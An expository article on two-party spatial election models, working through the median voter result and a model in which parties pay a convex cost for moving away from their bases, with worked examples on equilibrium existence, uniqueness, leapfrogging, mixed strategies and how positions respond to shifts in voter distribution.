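# Equilibrium positions of two parties on a left–right line when leaving the base is costly

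## Two parties on a line and the pull of the median voter

A spatial model of elections represents political views as points on a line from left to right. Each voter has a preferred point, each party chooses a position, and voters support the nearest party. The simplest version, called the Hotelling–Downs model, has two parties that care only about winning. Both end up at the preferred point of the median voter, who has as many voters to the left as to the right. This is called the median voter result.

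Real parties seldom take identical positions. One explanation is that leaving its base hurts a party. A move toward the opponent wins votes in the middle, but it may also drive away activists, split the party or open a space for a rival. Where the two parties end up then depends on how the votes gained compare with the harm, and in some cases no stable pair of positions exists.

### A small example

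The scale runs from −1 at the far left to 1 at the far right. The voter distribution describes where voters' preferred points lie on the scale, and its density at a point measures how concentrated voters are there. The share of voters between two points is the area under the density curve between them. If voters are spread evenly over the whole scale, the density is 1/2 everywhere, so a stretch of length 0.2 holds 10% of the voters. The median, m, is the point with half of the voters on each side, which is 0 when voters are spread evenly.

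Two parties, L and R, choose positions x_L and x_R at the same time. Everyone then votes for the nearer party. The voter who is indifferent between them stands at the midpoint, called the cut point:

z = (x_L + x_R) / 2

When L is to the left of R, it wins every voter to the left of the cut point z. For example, if L is at −0.4 and R is at 0.2, the cut point is −0.1, so L wins the 45% of voters between −1 and −0.1, and R wins the other 55%.

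L can do better by moving to −0.3. If R stays put, the cut point shifts to −0.05 and L's share rises to 47.5%. L is now further from the voters at the far left, but it is still nearer to them than R is, so it keeps them all. A small step inward always moves the cut point by half the step, and the party gains the voters in the strip that the cut point crosses. Here the gain is half of 0.1, times the density of 1/2, or 2.5 percentage points.

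A party's best response is the position that gives it the highest payoff, given where the other party stands. In the version that Osborne (2017), in *ECO316*, teaches, a party prefers winning to a tie and a tie to losing, and the margin is of no interest to it. Against R at 0.2, L then has many best responses: any position strictly between −0.2 and 0.2 is closer to the median than R is, and wins. (A party that counts votes has an odder problem. It does better and better as it creeps up on R from the left, toward a share of 60%, and drops to 50% if it lands exactly on 0.2. There is no best position, only a sequence of better ones.)

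A Nash equilibrium is a pair of positions in which each is a best response to the other, so that neither party gains by moving alone. The pair −0.4 and 0.2 fails the test, since L can turn defeat into victory. The parties choose simultaneously, but it helps to imagine them taking turns:

| Step | L | R | Cut point | L's share | R's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −0.4 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 45% | 55% |
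| L moves inward | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| R moves inward | −0.1 | 0.05 | −0.025 | 48.75% | 51.25% |
| L moves to the median | 0 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 51.25% | 48.75% |
| R moves to the median | 0 | 0 | none | 50% | 50% |

The moves stop at the last line. If R then moves to 0.1, the cut point shifts to 0.05, and R loses because its share falls to 47.5%.

Osborne gives a short proof that (m, m), with both parties at the median, is the only equilibrium for any distribution with a single median. A losing party can always move to m, where it wins if its opponent stands elsewhere and ties if its opponent is there too. Parties that tie away from the median must share one point or stand at equal distances on either side of m, and in both cases either party can win outright by moving to m.

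The parties' equilibrium positions depend only on the median of the voter distribution, not on the rest of its shape. Suppose the density falls linearly from 1 at the far left (−1) to 0 at the far right (1). The density is highest at −1 and the average voter position is about −0.33, but both parties stand at the median, which is 1 − √2, or about −0.41.

### Hotelling, Black and Downs

*Stability in Competition* (Hotelling, 1929) introduced the model to describe competition between shops. Buyers are spread evenly along a line, such as a town's main street, and each pays the cost of carrying goods home. They buy from the seller whose price plus transport cost is lower, so the market divides at the point where a buyer is indifferent between the two sellers, just as the cut point divides the voters. Hotelling also described equilibrium as a state in which neither seller can raise his profit by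 changing his own price, about twenty years before John Nash generalized the idea.

If the first seller has already settled and the second is free to choose, the second sets up as close to the first as possible, on the side with more customers. Hotelling saw the same crowding in the sweetness of cider and in the platforms of the Republicans and Democrats. The Democrats had once opposed protective tariffs but had since moved almost to the Republican position. Hotelling wrote that they had nothing to fear from "fanatical free-traders", because those voters would still prefer the Democrats to the Republicans. The result depends on this assumption that a party's base will keep voting for it as it moves toward its rival.

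d'Aspremont, Gabszewicz and Thisse (1979), in *On Hotelling's "Stability in Competition"*, showed that the principle of minimum differentiation, as the claim about crowding had come to be known, does not follow from Hotelling's economic model. When two shops stand almost side by side, either can take the other's customers with a small price cut, so prices do not settle. Parties charge no prices, so this objection does not apply to the voting game.

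In 1948, Duncan Black studied a committee, with no parties, that chooses among motions by voting on them two at a time. Aldrich (2023) explains in *Duncan Black* that the key idea was single-peaked preferences, meaning that each member has one favourite point and likes alternatives less the further they lie from it. The median member's favourite then beats every other motion. Against any motion to its right, the median member and everyone to the left vote for it, which makes a majority, and the same holds in the other direction. Black thus showed why the median wins, while Hotelling's argument was about why competitors crowd together.

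Downs (1957), in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, presents a theory of elections in which the two parties are teams of people who want office for its income, prestige and power, and who devise policies to win votes. On a scale from 0 to 100, with most voters near the middle, a party that starts at 25 and another that starts at 75 both move toward 50.

Downs, however, qualified Hotelling's result. Extreme voters may abstain once their party has moved so close to the other that they see no real difference, so the parties converge only if the centre holds more votes than they lose at the edges. If voters gather in two camps at opposite ends, the parties move apart. Downs also ruled out leapfrogging, a party's jump to the far side of its opponent, because he argued that voters would take it as a sign of unreliability. The standard picture of two identical parties at the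 centre is therefore much cruder than its source, as Grofman (2004) complains in *Downs and Two-Party Convergence*.

### What the median result assumes

Grofman counts more than a dozen assumptions behind the textbook version, including a single round of voting, a single policy dimension and exactly two parties. Four others are directly relevant to a party with a base.

Everyone votes, or at least nobody's decision to vote depends on where the parties stand. So L could move away from the far left in the example without losing voters there.

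The model assumes that the parties care only about votes or victory, but dropping this assumption alone need not change the result. Osborne considers two parties that care only about which policy the winner carries out, one with a favourite policy to the left of the median and one to the right. Both still choose the median. If the left party moves from there toward its favourite policy, it loses and the right party carries out the median policy, so the left party gains nothing by moving.

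That argument assumes that both parties know where the median is. A party that moves away from a known median is certain to lose to an opponent who stands there. If the parties are unsure where the median is, a small move outward only reduces a party's chance of winning, and the party may accept that in return for a policy it prefers.

Finally, nobody inside or outside a party penalizes it for changing position. For example, L can stand at −0.4 one day and at 0 the next.

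Grofman concludes that almost any departure from the standard assumptions is likely to pull the parties at least partly apart. Osborne's policy-minded parties are an exception, since they stay at the median. The effect depends on which assumption fails and which others fail with it.

### Why leaving the base costs something

The last of the four assumptions is probably the least plausible. Downs himself did not quite believe it. He argued that a party that suddenly drops its ideology convinces voters that it is unreliable, and that rational voters do not support unreliable parties. On this account, the party loses support because it changed, whatever voters think of its new position.

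Activists are another reason a party may stay away from the centre. Campaigns depend on donated money and time, and donors and volunteers tend to hold stronger views than the party's ordinary voters. If they lose enthusiasm for a candidate who has moved to the centre, the party has fewer resources to win votes there. Grofman notes that the threat of losing their support may be enough to deter the move, even if nobody carries it out.

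Base voters may also withdraw, either by staying home, which is the case Downs had in mind, or by voting for a minor party that has no chance, in the hope of frightening their own party back. Researchers disagree about how many do so. Wang (2025), in *Beyond the Median Voter Theorem*, finds the abstention story unconvincing for economic policy, because a British socialist would vote Labour over the Conservatives without hesitation, however moderate Labour had become. Hotelling made the same point about the free-traders, but Wang draws a different conclusion from it, which is that moderation still hurts the party even when these voters stay, because the party may split or a new party may take the position it left.

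If L and R both stand at the median and a third party enters just to their left, the newcomer takes nearly half of the vote and leaves the other two with about a quarter each. Osborne uses this case to show that two parties at the median are no longer in equilibrium once others can enter. A party that fears entry therefore has a reason to stay closer to its base, even if its whole base would support it in a two-way contest.

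Wang uses the British Labour Party to illustrate the danger of a split. On 24 January 1981, after the party had moved left under Michael Foot, a special conference gave the trade unions 40% of the vote in leadership elections and the party's MPs only 30%, according to the Journal of Liberal History's *SDP chronology* (2015). The next day four former cabinet ministers announced their break. Courea (2019), in *What happened last time Labour split?*, counts 28 Labour MPs who joined their new Social Democratic Party in 1981 and 1982. In the 1983 election the Social Democrats and their Liberal allies took 25% of the vote, about two points less than Labour.

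The case fits the theory a little awkwardly because Labour had moved outward. The split illustrates what a party can lose by moving away from some of its own members, but it is weak evidence of what a party loses by moderating. The loss is also hard to measure in votes. Labour's share fell by 9.4 points between 1979 and 1983, but Prospect's *Did the SDP really split the left in 1983?* (2019) estimates, from the second choices of voters who had switched to the alliance, that Labour would have lost about 4 points even without the alliance's surge. The Conservatives would have gained slightly more than Labour from its absence.

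There are two ways to bring such costs into the game. One is to include a penalty in the party's payoff. Wang makes the payoff equal to the party's votes minus a deviation cost, D, which is lowest at the party's base position, b, and grows as the party moves away in either direction. A convenient form is D = k(x − b)², where x is the party's position and the cost weight k sets the size of the penalty. Suppose voters are evenly spread, as in the example, R is to the right of the median, and L has a base position of −0.6 and a k of 0.5. A move from −0.6 to −0.4 wins L 5% of the vote and raises D by the equivalent of 2%. A move from −0.2 to 0 wins another 5% but raises D by 10%. L stops short of the median, at the point where the next step would raise D by as much as it wins in votes.

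The other way is to leave D out and derive the penalty from what parties and voters want. Party leaders who care about policy lose something when they win on a platform they dislike, and a party loses votes when its supporters abstain because it is too far from them. D applies whether a party wins or loses, while leaders who care only about policy regret a platform only if it is carried out. The direct penalty is easier to work with, but it combines the effects of activists, splits and rivals in one number, k, and the modeller still has to explain where k comes from.

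## Equilibrium positions when leaving the base is costly

When two parties both weigh votes against the cost of leaving their bases, the votes each can win depend on where the other stands, so in equilibrium each party's position must be a best response to the other's. Wang's model, which includes this cost, gives simple formulas for the two positions. However, Wang's proof that an equilibrium always exists has a gap, and for some electorates there is no equilibrium in which each party takes a single definite position.

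### The two payoffs

In this model, people who vote choose the nearer party. A voter stays home if the cost of voting, such as the time it takes, exceeds their motivation to vote, such as a sense of duty. Motivation is lowest near the median and rises toward the extremes. In one of Wang's examples, half of the voters at the centre vote, and everyone at the two ends does. The effective density, h, is the density of voters at a point multiplied by the share of them who vote.

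Whether people vote does not depend on where the parties stand, so the total number of votes is fixed and every vote L gains is one R loses.

With L to the left of R and the cut point z halfway between them, the payoffs are

U_L = (area under h from −1 to z) − D_L(x_L)

U_R = (area under h from z to 1) − D_R(x_R)

The areas are vote shares, so a D of 0.05 hurts a party as much as losing 5% of the electorate. Wang assumes that D is smooth and convex. Convexity means that each further step away from the base adds at least as much to D as the step before.

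### What the equilibrium conditions balance

A small step of length s toward R moves the cut point by s/2 and wins L about h(z) · s/2 in votes. Its penalty rises by about D_L′(x_L) · s, where D_L′ is the marginal cost, the rate at which the penalty grows with distance. At a best response the two are equal. The same reasoning applies to R, with the sign reversed because R moves left. An equilibrium with the parties apart must therefore satisfy

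D_L′(x_L) = h(z)/2 = −D_R′(x_R)

Both parties compete for the voters at the cut point, so a step of a given length gains each party the same number of votes. One number, h(z)/2, therefore fixes both positions. Given a value for h(z)/2, each party's position is the point where its marginal cost reaches that value. It remains only to check that half the density at the midpoint of the two positions equals the assumed value.

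Both parties leave their bases whenever any voters at the cut point vote. The marginal penalty is zero at the base, so a small first step inward wins votes with almost no penalty. This result depends on D being smooth. If the penalty were c times the distance from the base, the marginal penalty would be c even for the first step, and a party would stay at its base whenever c was at least h(z)/2.

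### Quadratic costs

When D = k(x − b)², the marginal cost is 2k(x − b), and the conditions become

x_L = b_L + h(z)/(4k_L)

x_R = b_R − h(z)/(4k_R)

A party with half the cost weight of its opponent moves twice as far from its base. The positions still depend on z, which is their midpoint. Averaging the two formulas gives an equation in z alone:

z = (b_L + b_R)/2 + (h(z)/8) · (1/k_L − 1/k_R)

If the cost weights are equal, the last term is zero, and the cut point is the midpoint of the two bases however voters are distributed. The same holds for other cost curves if one party's curve is the mirror image of the other's. Wang illustrates this with left-skewed, bell-shaped and right-skewed electorates, and the solution is symmetrical around the centre in all three.

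Unlike the median result, these formulas do not involve the median when the cost weights are equal. The only fact about voters that affects the equilibrium positions is the number of voters at the midpoint between the bases.

As an example, suppose voters follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, and everyone votes. About 5% of these voters stand beyond −1 or 1, and they vote like everyone else. The bases are −0.7 and 0.7, and k is 0.6 for both parties. The cut point is 0, where the density is 0.798. Each party moves 0.798/2.4, or about 0.33, from its base, so L stands at about −0.37 and R at about 0.37. Together they close a little under half the distance between their bases.

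The conditions only compare a position with its close neighbours. To confirm the equilibrium, one has to compare L's payoff at −0.37 with its payoff everywhere else while R stays at 0.37:

| L's position | L's share | Penalty | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.7 (its base) | 37.0% | 0 | 0.370 |
| −0.5 | 44.7% | 0.024 | 0.423 |
| −0.37 | 50.0% | 0.066 | 0.434 |
| −0.2 | 56.7% | 0.150 | 0.417 |
| 0 (the median) | 64.3% | 0.294 | 0.349 |
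| Just to the right of R | 23.1% | 0.684 | −0.453 |

L could win the election outright by moving to −0.2, but it would lose more by leaving its base than it would gain from the extra votes. In the last row, L leapfrogs its opponent, which is a very bad move here. *Costly Voting in the Hotelling-Downs Model* (2026) likewise checks moves to both sides of the opponent before accepting a pair of positions as an equilibrium.

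When the cost weights are unequal, the equation for z takes a few iterations to solve. Suppose k_R rises to 1.2 while k_L stays at 0.6. At z = 0 the density is 0.798, which gives a new z of 0.083. The density at 0.083 is 0.787, which gives z = 0.082, and further iterations barely change z. The equilibrium positions are then −0.37 for L and 0.54 for R.

### When the parties still meet at the median

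A penalty does not always keep the parties apart. Suppose both stand at the median of those who vote and split the votes evenly. If L steps back toward its base, it loses h(m)/2 in votes for each unit of distance and saves D_L′(m). It stays if the saving is no larger than the loss. For both parties to stay, each must have a marginal cost at the median, ignoring its sign, of at most h(m)/2. (If costs curve only weakly, a longer retreat could pay even when a short one does not, so the condition is necessary but not quite sufficient. It is sufficient in the examples here.)

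No other shared position can be an equilibrium. As in the game without penalties, either party could win a majority by moving slightly toward the median, and such a small move adds almost nothing to its penalty.

In the normal example, with bases 0.7 from the median, the parties converge fully when k is at most about 0.285, so the median result holds exactly for small penalties. A party that moves away from the median loses votes in proportion to the distance, and the reduction in a weak penalty never makes up for that loss.

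The formulas for separate positions are not valid below this value of k. At k = 0.2 they give positions of about 0.30 for L and −0.30 for R, so the parties have passed each other. The payoff formulas still count every voter to the left of the cut point as L's, although those voters are now closer to R. The actual equilibrium has both parties at 0. Wang states that in equilibrium L always stands between its base and R, and R between L and its own base. The argument supports only the claim that neither party moves outward from its base. Whether L ends up to the left of R has to be checked in each case.

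### Why an equilibrium may not exist

Wang's existence proof relies on a fixed-point theorem that requires each party to choose from a closed interval and the payoffs to change continuously with the parties' positions. The first condition holds here, but the second does not.

If the same electorate has its mean at 0.3 instead of 0 and R is at 0, L wins the 27% of voters to the left of 0 when it is just to the left of R, and the other 73% when it is just to the right. L's payoff therefore jumps as it passes R, wherever R stands except at the median. Wang's formulas show no jump because they still assign L the voters on the left after it has crossed to the right of R.

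Even continuous payoffs would not have guaranteed a pure-strategy equilibrium, in which each party takes a definite position. Glicksberg (1952), in *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem*, showed that a game with continuous payoffs has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, where a player may choose at random from a fixed distribution. The usual theorem for pure strategies, which Wolitzky (2024) gives in *Lecture 1*, also requires each player's payoff to be quasi-concave in the player's own choice. On a line, this means that the payoff never falls and then rises again as the player moves along it. Wang mentions quasi-concavity, but only as a condition for uniqueness.

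An example shows that the gap matters. The mean stays at 0.3 and the bases at ∓0.7, but k falls to 0.25. The cut point is still 0, where the density is now 0.666. Each party moves 0.666 from its base, so the conditions put L at −0.03 and R at 0.03. L wins 27% of the vote and incurs a penalty of 0.11, for a payoff of about 0.16. If L jumps just past R, only slightly further from its base, it wins 70% and the penalty is 0.13, for a payoff of about 0.57. The positions given by the conditions are therefore not an equilibrium.

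No other pair of positions is an equilibrium either. Because the cost weights are equal, the cut point must be 0, so ∓0.03 is the only solution with L on the left. The parties cannot share the median at 0.3, because L's marginal cost there is 0.5, which exceeds h/2 = 0.4, so L would move back toward its base.

The remaining pairs, those with L to the right of R, are never equilibria in this model. If L is to the right of both R and its own base, b_L, a small step left brings it closer to both, which wins votes and lowers its penalty. So in any equilibrium with L to the right of R, L must be at or to the left of b_L and, by the same logic, R must be at or to the right of b_R. But b_L is to the left of b_R, so L would be to the left of R, which is a contradiction.

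Ray and Pai (2026), in *Single-Peakedness Does Not Prevent Leapfrogging under Abstention*, prove a similar result for parties that care first about winning and only then about their platform. If the same people vote whatever the parties do, no equilibrium has each party beyond the other's ideal point. They also construct such an equilibrium with four voters who stay home unless a party comes close enough to them. In it, a party that returned to its own ideal point would lose because the voters on its new side would stop voting.

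In the failed case, if the parties take turns moving, their positions cycle. Each party moves just to the right of the other, because most voters are still further right, and they continue in small steps until they reach about 0.29. There, only a slim majority of voters is still further right and L's penalty has grown, so L moves back to about 0.08. R then moves to just right of L, and the cycle repeats.

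If each party has the best position available on its own side of the other, and the median lies between them, the pair is an equilibrium because neither party can gain by leapfrogging the other. Suppose R is at or to the right of the median, so at least half of the voters are to its left. L could then win at least as many votes by stopping just short of R as by jumping past it, and at a slightly lower penalty. L's present position is at least as good as stopping just short, so L cannot gain by jumping. The same reasoning applies to R. In the failed case, the median was at 0.3 and both parties were to its left, so this result did not apply.

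The median re-enters the model here. It has no influence on where the conditions put the parties when cost weights are equal, but it largely decides whether they will stay there. The table shows this for the electorate with a mean of 0.3:

| k | Positions from the conditions | L's payoff there | L's payoff just past R | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | none with L on the left | – | – | both at 0.3 |
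| 0.25 | ∓0.03 | 0.16 | 0.57 | none |
| 0.30 | ∓0.14 | 0.18 | 0.41 | none |
| 0.35 | ∓0.22 | 0.19 | 0.26 | none |
| 0.40 | ∓0.28 | 0.20 | 0.13 | ∓0.28 |
| 0.60 | ∓0.42 | 0.23 | −0.35 | ∓0.42 |

There is no equilibrium for k between about 0.20 and 0.37, because the penalty is high enough to move L away from the median but doesn't stop it from jumping past R. At k = 0.4 the median is still slightly to the right of both parties, but the penalty for jumping past R outweighs the gain.

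These failures matter less if parties can't jump over each other. Wang's penalty depends only on the distance from the base and adds nothing for crossing the opponent. Downs ruled leapfrogging out, and Ray and Pai cite a 2001 study by James Adams which found that parties rarely do it. If jumps are impossible, ∓0.03 is an equilibrium, since neither party can gain by moving on its own side. An extra penalty for crossing could also make it an equilibrium, but at k = 0.25 the penalty would have to be worth about 40% of the vote to stop L from jumping.

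### How many equilibria there can be

Wang argues that if payoffs are strictly quasi-concave, each party has exactly one best response to any position of its opponent, and that the two best-response curves therefore meet at a single point. The last step does not follow, because the curves can cross several times even when each party always has exactly one best response.

In *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*, Rosen (1965) proved uniqueness under a stronger condition that involves all players' payoffs at once. Game theory slides from the University of Pisa call it diagonal strict concavity. With two parties, it requires that for any two different pairs of positions, the change in each party's position times the change in its marginal payoff, summed over both parties, is negative. This implies that each party's payoff is strictly concave in its own position,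 but the reverse is not generally true.

In Wang's model, the condition holds if the curvature of each party's cost, D″, is everywhere greater than |h′|/4, where h′ is the slope of the effective density. The equilibrium conditions then have at most one solution with L on the left.

There is only one solution if the curvature of both costs is always above some number c, and c is at least a quarter of the steepest slope of h. To see why, suppose there were two solutions, and h(z)/2 was larger in the second by some amount q. L would then stand further right in the second solution and R further left, but neither would move by more than q/c. The two moves partly cancel in the midpoint z, so z would shift by less than q/(2c). Over that distance, h(z)/2 would change by less than q/(4c) times the steepest slope of h, which is at most q. This contradicts the assumption that h(z)/2 differs by exactly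 q, so there cannot be a second solution.

For quadratic costs the curvature is 2k, so k must exceed one eighth of the steepest slope of the voter density. For a normal electorate with a standard deviation of 0.5, k must exceed about 0.12. The failed case above, with k = 0.25, easily meets this condition, which limits the number of solutions but does not stop a party from leapfrogging the other.

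When the density changes sharply from one place to the next, several solutions can appear. Suppose the density is 0.3 everywhere to the left of 0 and 0.7 everywhere to the right. L has its base at −0.8 and a k of 0.5, and R has its base at 0.7 and a k of 1. Two pairs of positions satisfy the conditions:

- L at −0.65 and R at 0.625, with the cut point in the thinly populated left half
- L at −0.45 and R at 0.525, with the cut point in the crowded right half

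Neither is an equilibrium. In the first pair L raises its payoff from 0.285 to 0.300 by moving to −0.45, and in the second it raises it from 0.265 to 0.270 by moving back to −0.65. L's payoff has two peaks, because a step inward suddenly wins more than twice as many votes once the cut point passes 0. The median, at about 0.29, lies between the parties in both pairs, so leapfrogging has nothing to do with this failure. (Wang assumes a smooth density, but a steep slope in place of the sudden step gives the same result.)

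The conditions may have several solutions, but there is never more than one pure-strategy equilibrium with the parties apart. The proof uses a technique from a different game. In *Equilibria of the Colonel Blotto Games with Costs*, Kaźmierowski (2024) studies two commanders who divide costly troops among several battlefields, and adds each commander's costs to the other's payoff. Neither commander controls the other's costs, so this changes nobody's best choice, but it makes the game zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is always the other's loss.

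The same device works for Wang's parties because the total vote is fixed. Hwang and Rey-Bellet's *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (2016) treats such disguised zero-sum games in general, including games in which players choose from a continuous range. One of its examples is a contest for a prize in which effort is costly.

In a two-player zero-sum game, equilibria are interchangeable, so if there are two, L's position from one and R's from the other also form an equilibrium. Suppose Wang's game had two equilibria with the parties apart. Both of L's positions would then be equilibrium choices against the same position of R. The equilibrium conditions require L's marginal cost to equal R's in size, so it would be the same at both of L's positions. With a strictly convex cost, where every further step costs more than the last, only one position has a given marginal cost. L's two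 positions must be the same, and so must R's. Wang's conclusion about uniqueness is therefore largely right, but the reason given for it is wrong.

### What mixed strategies can rescue

When no pair of fixed positions is stable, there may still be an equilibrium in which a party chooses its position at random. The example with two levels of density has one in which R stands at 0.55 and L chooses −0.45 with probability 3/4 and −0.65 with probability 1/4.

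Against R at 0.55, L gets a payoff of about 0.274 from either of its two positions and less from any other, so it has no reason to prefer one of the two. R does not know on which side of 0 the cut point will fall. The density there is 0.7 with probability 3/4 and 0.3 with probability 1/4, which gives an expected density of 0.6, so a small step inward wins R an expected 0.3 votes per unit of distance. R's marginal cost at 0.55 is also 0.3, so R balances votes against cost as before, but using an average density.

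In the leapfrogging example the jumps in the payoffs stand in the way of Glicksberg's theorem. Reny (2020), in *Nash Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games*, surveys results that cover such cases, and describes one by Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin from 1986 that fits Wang's game if parties at the same point split the votes evenly. It has three main requirements:

- Payoffs jump only along certain lines, such as where the players make the same choice. Here they jump only where L and R coincide.
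- A player at a jump loses practically nothing by choosing at random from a tiny interval around that point. A party level with its opponent has half of the votes, and if it lands on either side with equal chance, it still expects half.
- The sum of the payoffs never drops suddenly at a point when the players approach it. Here the sum is the total vote minus the two penalties, which does not jump at all.

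An equilibrium in mixed strategies therefore exists for every electorate and every pair of penalties that Wang's assumptions allow. Reny adds that one can approach an equilibrium by limiting the parties to a finite list of positions and making the list ever finer. Any limit of the equilibria of these simpler games is an equilibrium of the original game.

Knowing that an equilibrium exists tells us little about where the parties will be, but some facts about the leapfrogging example follow without solving it. L can always stand at the median, 0.3, where it gets at least half of the votes and incurs a penalty of 0.25. L's expected payoff in every equilibrium is therefore at least 0.25, well above the 0.16 that it gets at −0.03. R can secure at least 0.46 in the same way.

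A mixed equilibrium is also a less convincing prediction for parties than for a goalkeeper facing a penalty kick. It is stable only if neither party can see the other's choice and respond. In the leapfrogging example, once both platforms are public, at least one party will wish it had chosen differently. If it can still change its platform before the election, the leapfrogging starts again.

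## How the positions respond to the voter distribution and to the costs

When a pure-strategy equilibrium exists, one can change a single feature of the model, such as the voters' views or one party's cost weight, and compare the parties' positions before and after. Economists call this comparative statics. In Wang's model, if public opinion moves to the right while the parties' bases stay put, the parties move either closer together or further apart, rather than both moving right. The voters near the cut point determine which happens.

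### Why the parties never shift in the same direction

In an equilibrium with the parties apart, each party's marginal cost equals q = h(z)/2, the votes it gains per unit of distance it moves inward. Suppose the electorate changes but the bases and costs do not. If q rises, each party must be further from its base, where its marginal cost is higher, so L moves right and R moves left. If q falls, both move back toward their bases. A change in the electorate alone therefore cannot move both parties to the right, because they always move in opposite directions.

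The cut point may move along with the parties, so it takes one more step to show that extra voters at the old cut point raise q. For any q, let z(q) be the midpoint of the two positions at which the marginal costs equal q, and let

e(q) = h(z(q))/2 − q

In equilibrium, e(q) = 0. At q = 0 both parties stand at their bases, and e is positive if there are voters at the midpoint between them. If e is zero at only one value of q, it is therefore positive below that value and negative above it. Adding voters at the old cut point makes e positive at the old q, so the equilibrium q rises and both parties move inward. Removing voters there moves both parties outward.

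For a small change, the distances are easy to work out. Let δ be the rise in the effective density at the cut point. Then

L moves right by δ · D_R″ / (2M)

R moves left by δ · D_L″ / (2M)

M = D_L″D_R″ + (h′(z)/4)(D_L″ − D_R″)

M is positive at any equilibrium where both payoffs curve downward. The second derivatives of the payoffs, h′/4 − D_L″ for L and −h′/4 − D_R″ for R, are both negative there, and M is their product plus (h′/4)².

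Both parties' marginal costs have to change by the same amount, so the party whose marginal cost rises more slowly moves further. For small changes, the ratio of L's move to R's is D_R″ to D_L″. With quadratic costs, the ratio is k_R to k_L for changes of any size.

These results apply to parties that take different positions. If the penalty is weak enough that both parties stand at the median, they move with it. With bases at ∓0.7, k = 0.15 and normally distributed voters with a standard deviation of 0.5, a shift in the voters' mean from 0 to 0.3 moves both parties from 0 to 0.3. With k = 0.3, the parties start at about ∓0.04, and after the same shift there is no pure-strategy equilibrium.

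### Turnout

Turnout is part of the effective density, so it affects positions in the same way as opinion does. If k is 0.6, the voters' mean is 0 and everyone votes, the parties stand at ∓0.37. If only half of the voters at each point turn out, the density at the cut point falls to 0.40 and the parties move out to ∓0.53. Higher turnout at the far left gives L more votes without changing either party's position, unless it moves the median so far that one party gains by leapfrogging the other.

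The level of turnout matters because the penalty is in fixed units. Halving everybody's turnout has the same effect on positions as doubling both cost weights. In *Costly Voting in the Hotelling-Downs Model*, where candidates face no penalty, the level of turnout has no effect of its own. How far apart the candidates stand depends instead on how strongly turnout responds to the difference between their platforms. In Wang's model, turnout does not respond to the platforms, so the two results do not conflict.

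### When opinion moves right and the left party moves left

In the same electorate, turnout is full, the parties' bases are at −0.7 and 0.7, and both parties have a cost weight of k = 0.6. If the voters' mean moves to the right, the cut point stays at 0 because the cost weights are equal.

| Voters' mean | Density at the cut point | L | R | R's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.798 | −0.37 | 0.37 | 50% |
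| 0.1 | 0.782 | −0.37 | 0.37 | 58% |
| 0.2 | 0.737 | −0.39 | 0.39 | 66% |
| 0.3 | 0.666 | −0.42 | 0.42 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 0.484 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 84% |

L loses nearly half of its votes as the mean moves from 0 to 0.3, and it moves left in response. The shift leaves fewer voters near the cut point and puts more of them far on R's side, where a small move by L does not change their votes. If L went back from −0.42 to −0.37, it would gain 1.9% of the vote but raise its penalty by the equivalent of 2.0%. R moves right because it too has fewer votes at stake in the middle, and it gives up almost nothing by returning toward its base.

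The parties' positions do not depend on the direction in which opinion moves. If the mean moved to −0.3 instead, the parties would again be at ∓0.42, but L would be the party with 73%. If the mean started at −0.3 and moved to 0, opinion would move right but the parties would move closer together, because the bulk of the voters would be approaching the cut point.

A share of 27% is a poor result for L, but losing the election doesn't make it worse, because the parties in Wang's model place no special value on winning.

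The result also depends on the bases staying put. A party's activists and members come from the same public as its voters, so if public opinion changes for good, theirs probably does too. Suppose both bases move right by the same 0.3 as the voters, to −0.4 and 1. Both parties then also move right by 0.3, L to −0.07 and R to 0.67, and each wins half of the vote. If the bases move only half as far as the voters, the parties stand at −0.23 and 0.53, so both have still moved right, R slightly further than L. Even a small movement of the bases can reverse L's response. L stays where it was if the bases move about a seventh as far as the voters, and moves right if they move any further.

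Whether real parties follow opinion therefore depends partly on how quickly their bases do. Wang's model is static and takes the bases as given, but one might expect parties to move outward soon after a swing in opinion and shift together later.

When only one base moves, the party that depends on it always moves in the same direction. If the voters' mean is 0 and L's base moves from −0.7 to −0.9, L moves from −0.37 to −0.57. R stays at about 0.37, and R's vote share rises to 58%. R's response depends on the density of voters where the cut point moves. If the voters' mean is −0.3, L's move left shifts the cut point toward a denser part of the distribution, and R also moves left, from 0.42 to 0.39.

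Other models in which the parties take different positions give very different results. In Bonomi's *Divide and Diverge* (2026), the parties have no bases. Each additional unit of political power is worth less to them than the one before, and a common shock to their popularity makes the election result uncertain. Each party's platform is a weighted average of all voters' positions. The party on the left gives more weight to voters on the left, who stay loyal to it when the shock goes against it.

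For example, take three groups of equal size at −0.6, 0 and 0.6, and suppose a share s of the vote is worth 2s − s² to a party. The left platform then gives the three groups weights of 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9, and the right platform reverses these weights, so the platforms are at −0.27 and 0.27. If the group on the right moves out to 0.9, the left platform shifts to −0.23 and the right one to 0.43. Both parties move right in response to voters far from the cut point. Bonomi also proves that the gap between the platforms widens whenever voters on both sides of the median move outward. In Wang's model, the parties would not move if such a change left the density at the cut point the same.

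### Two peaks

Downs expected the parties to stay apart when voters form two camps. *Beyond the Median Voter* (2024) quotes his warning that a change of government would then cause "a radical alteration in policy", but argues that the parties may still come to resemble each other when they compete on several dimensions. Wang's model allows an exception to Downs's expectation even on one dimension, because the outcome depends on the number of voters in the valley between the two peaks. A shallow valley can hold more voters than the middle of a flat electorate or one with a single broad peak.

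The table compares four electorates, all centred on 0, with bases at ∓0.7 and k = 0.6. Each of the two camps is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.25 and contains half of the voters.

| Electorate | Density at 0 | Positions |
|---|---|---|
| One peak, standard deviation 0.5 | 0.80 | ∓0.37 |
| Two camps centred on ∓0.3 | 0.78 | ∓0.38 |
| Evenly spread from −1 to 1 | 0.50 | ∓0.49 |
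| Two camps centred on ∓0.5 | 0.22 | ∓0.61 |

If an evenly spread electorate gathers into camps at ∓0.3, each party moves more than 0.1 toward the other, but if the camps form at ∓0.5, the parties move apart by about as much. A single wide peak can also separate the parties, since a normal electorate with a standard deviation of 0.8 gives the same positions as an even spread. Wang notes that a change from one peak to two usually, but not always, moves the parties outward, and computes an example of each case.

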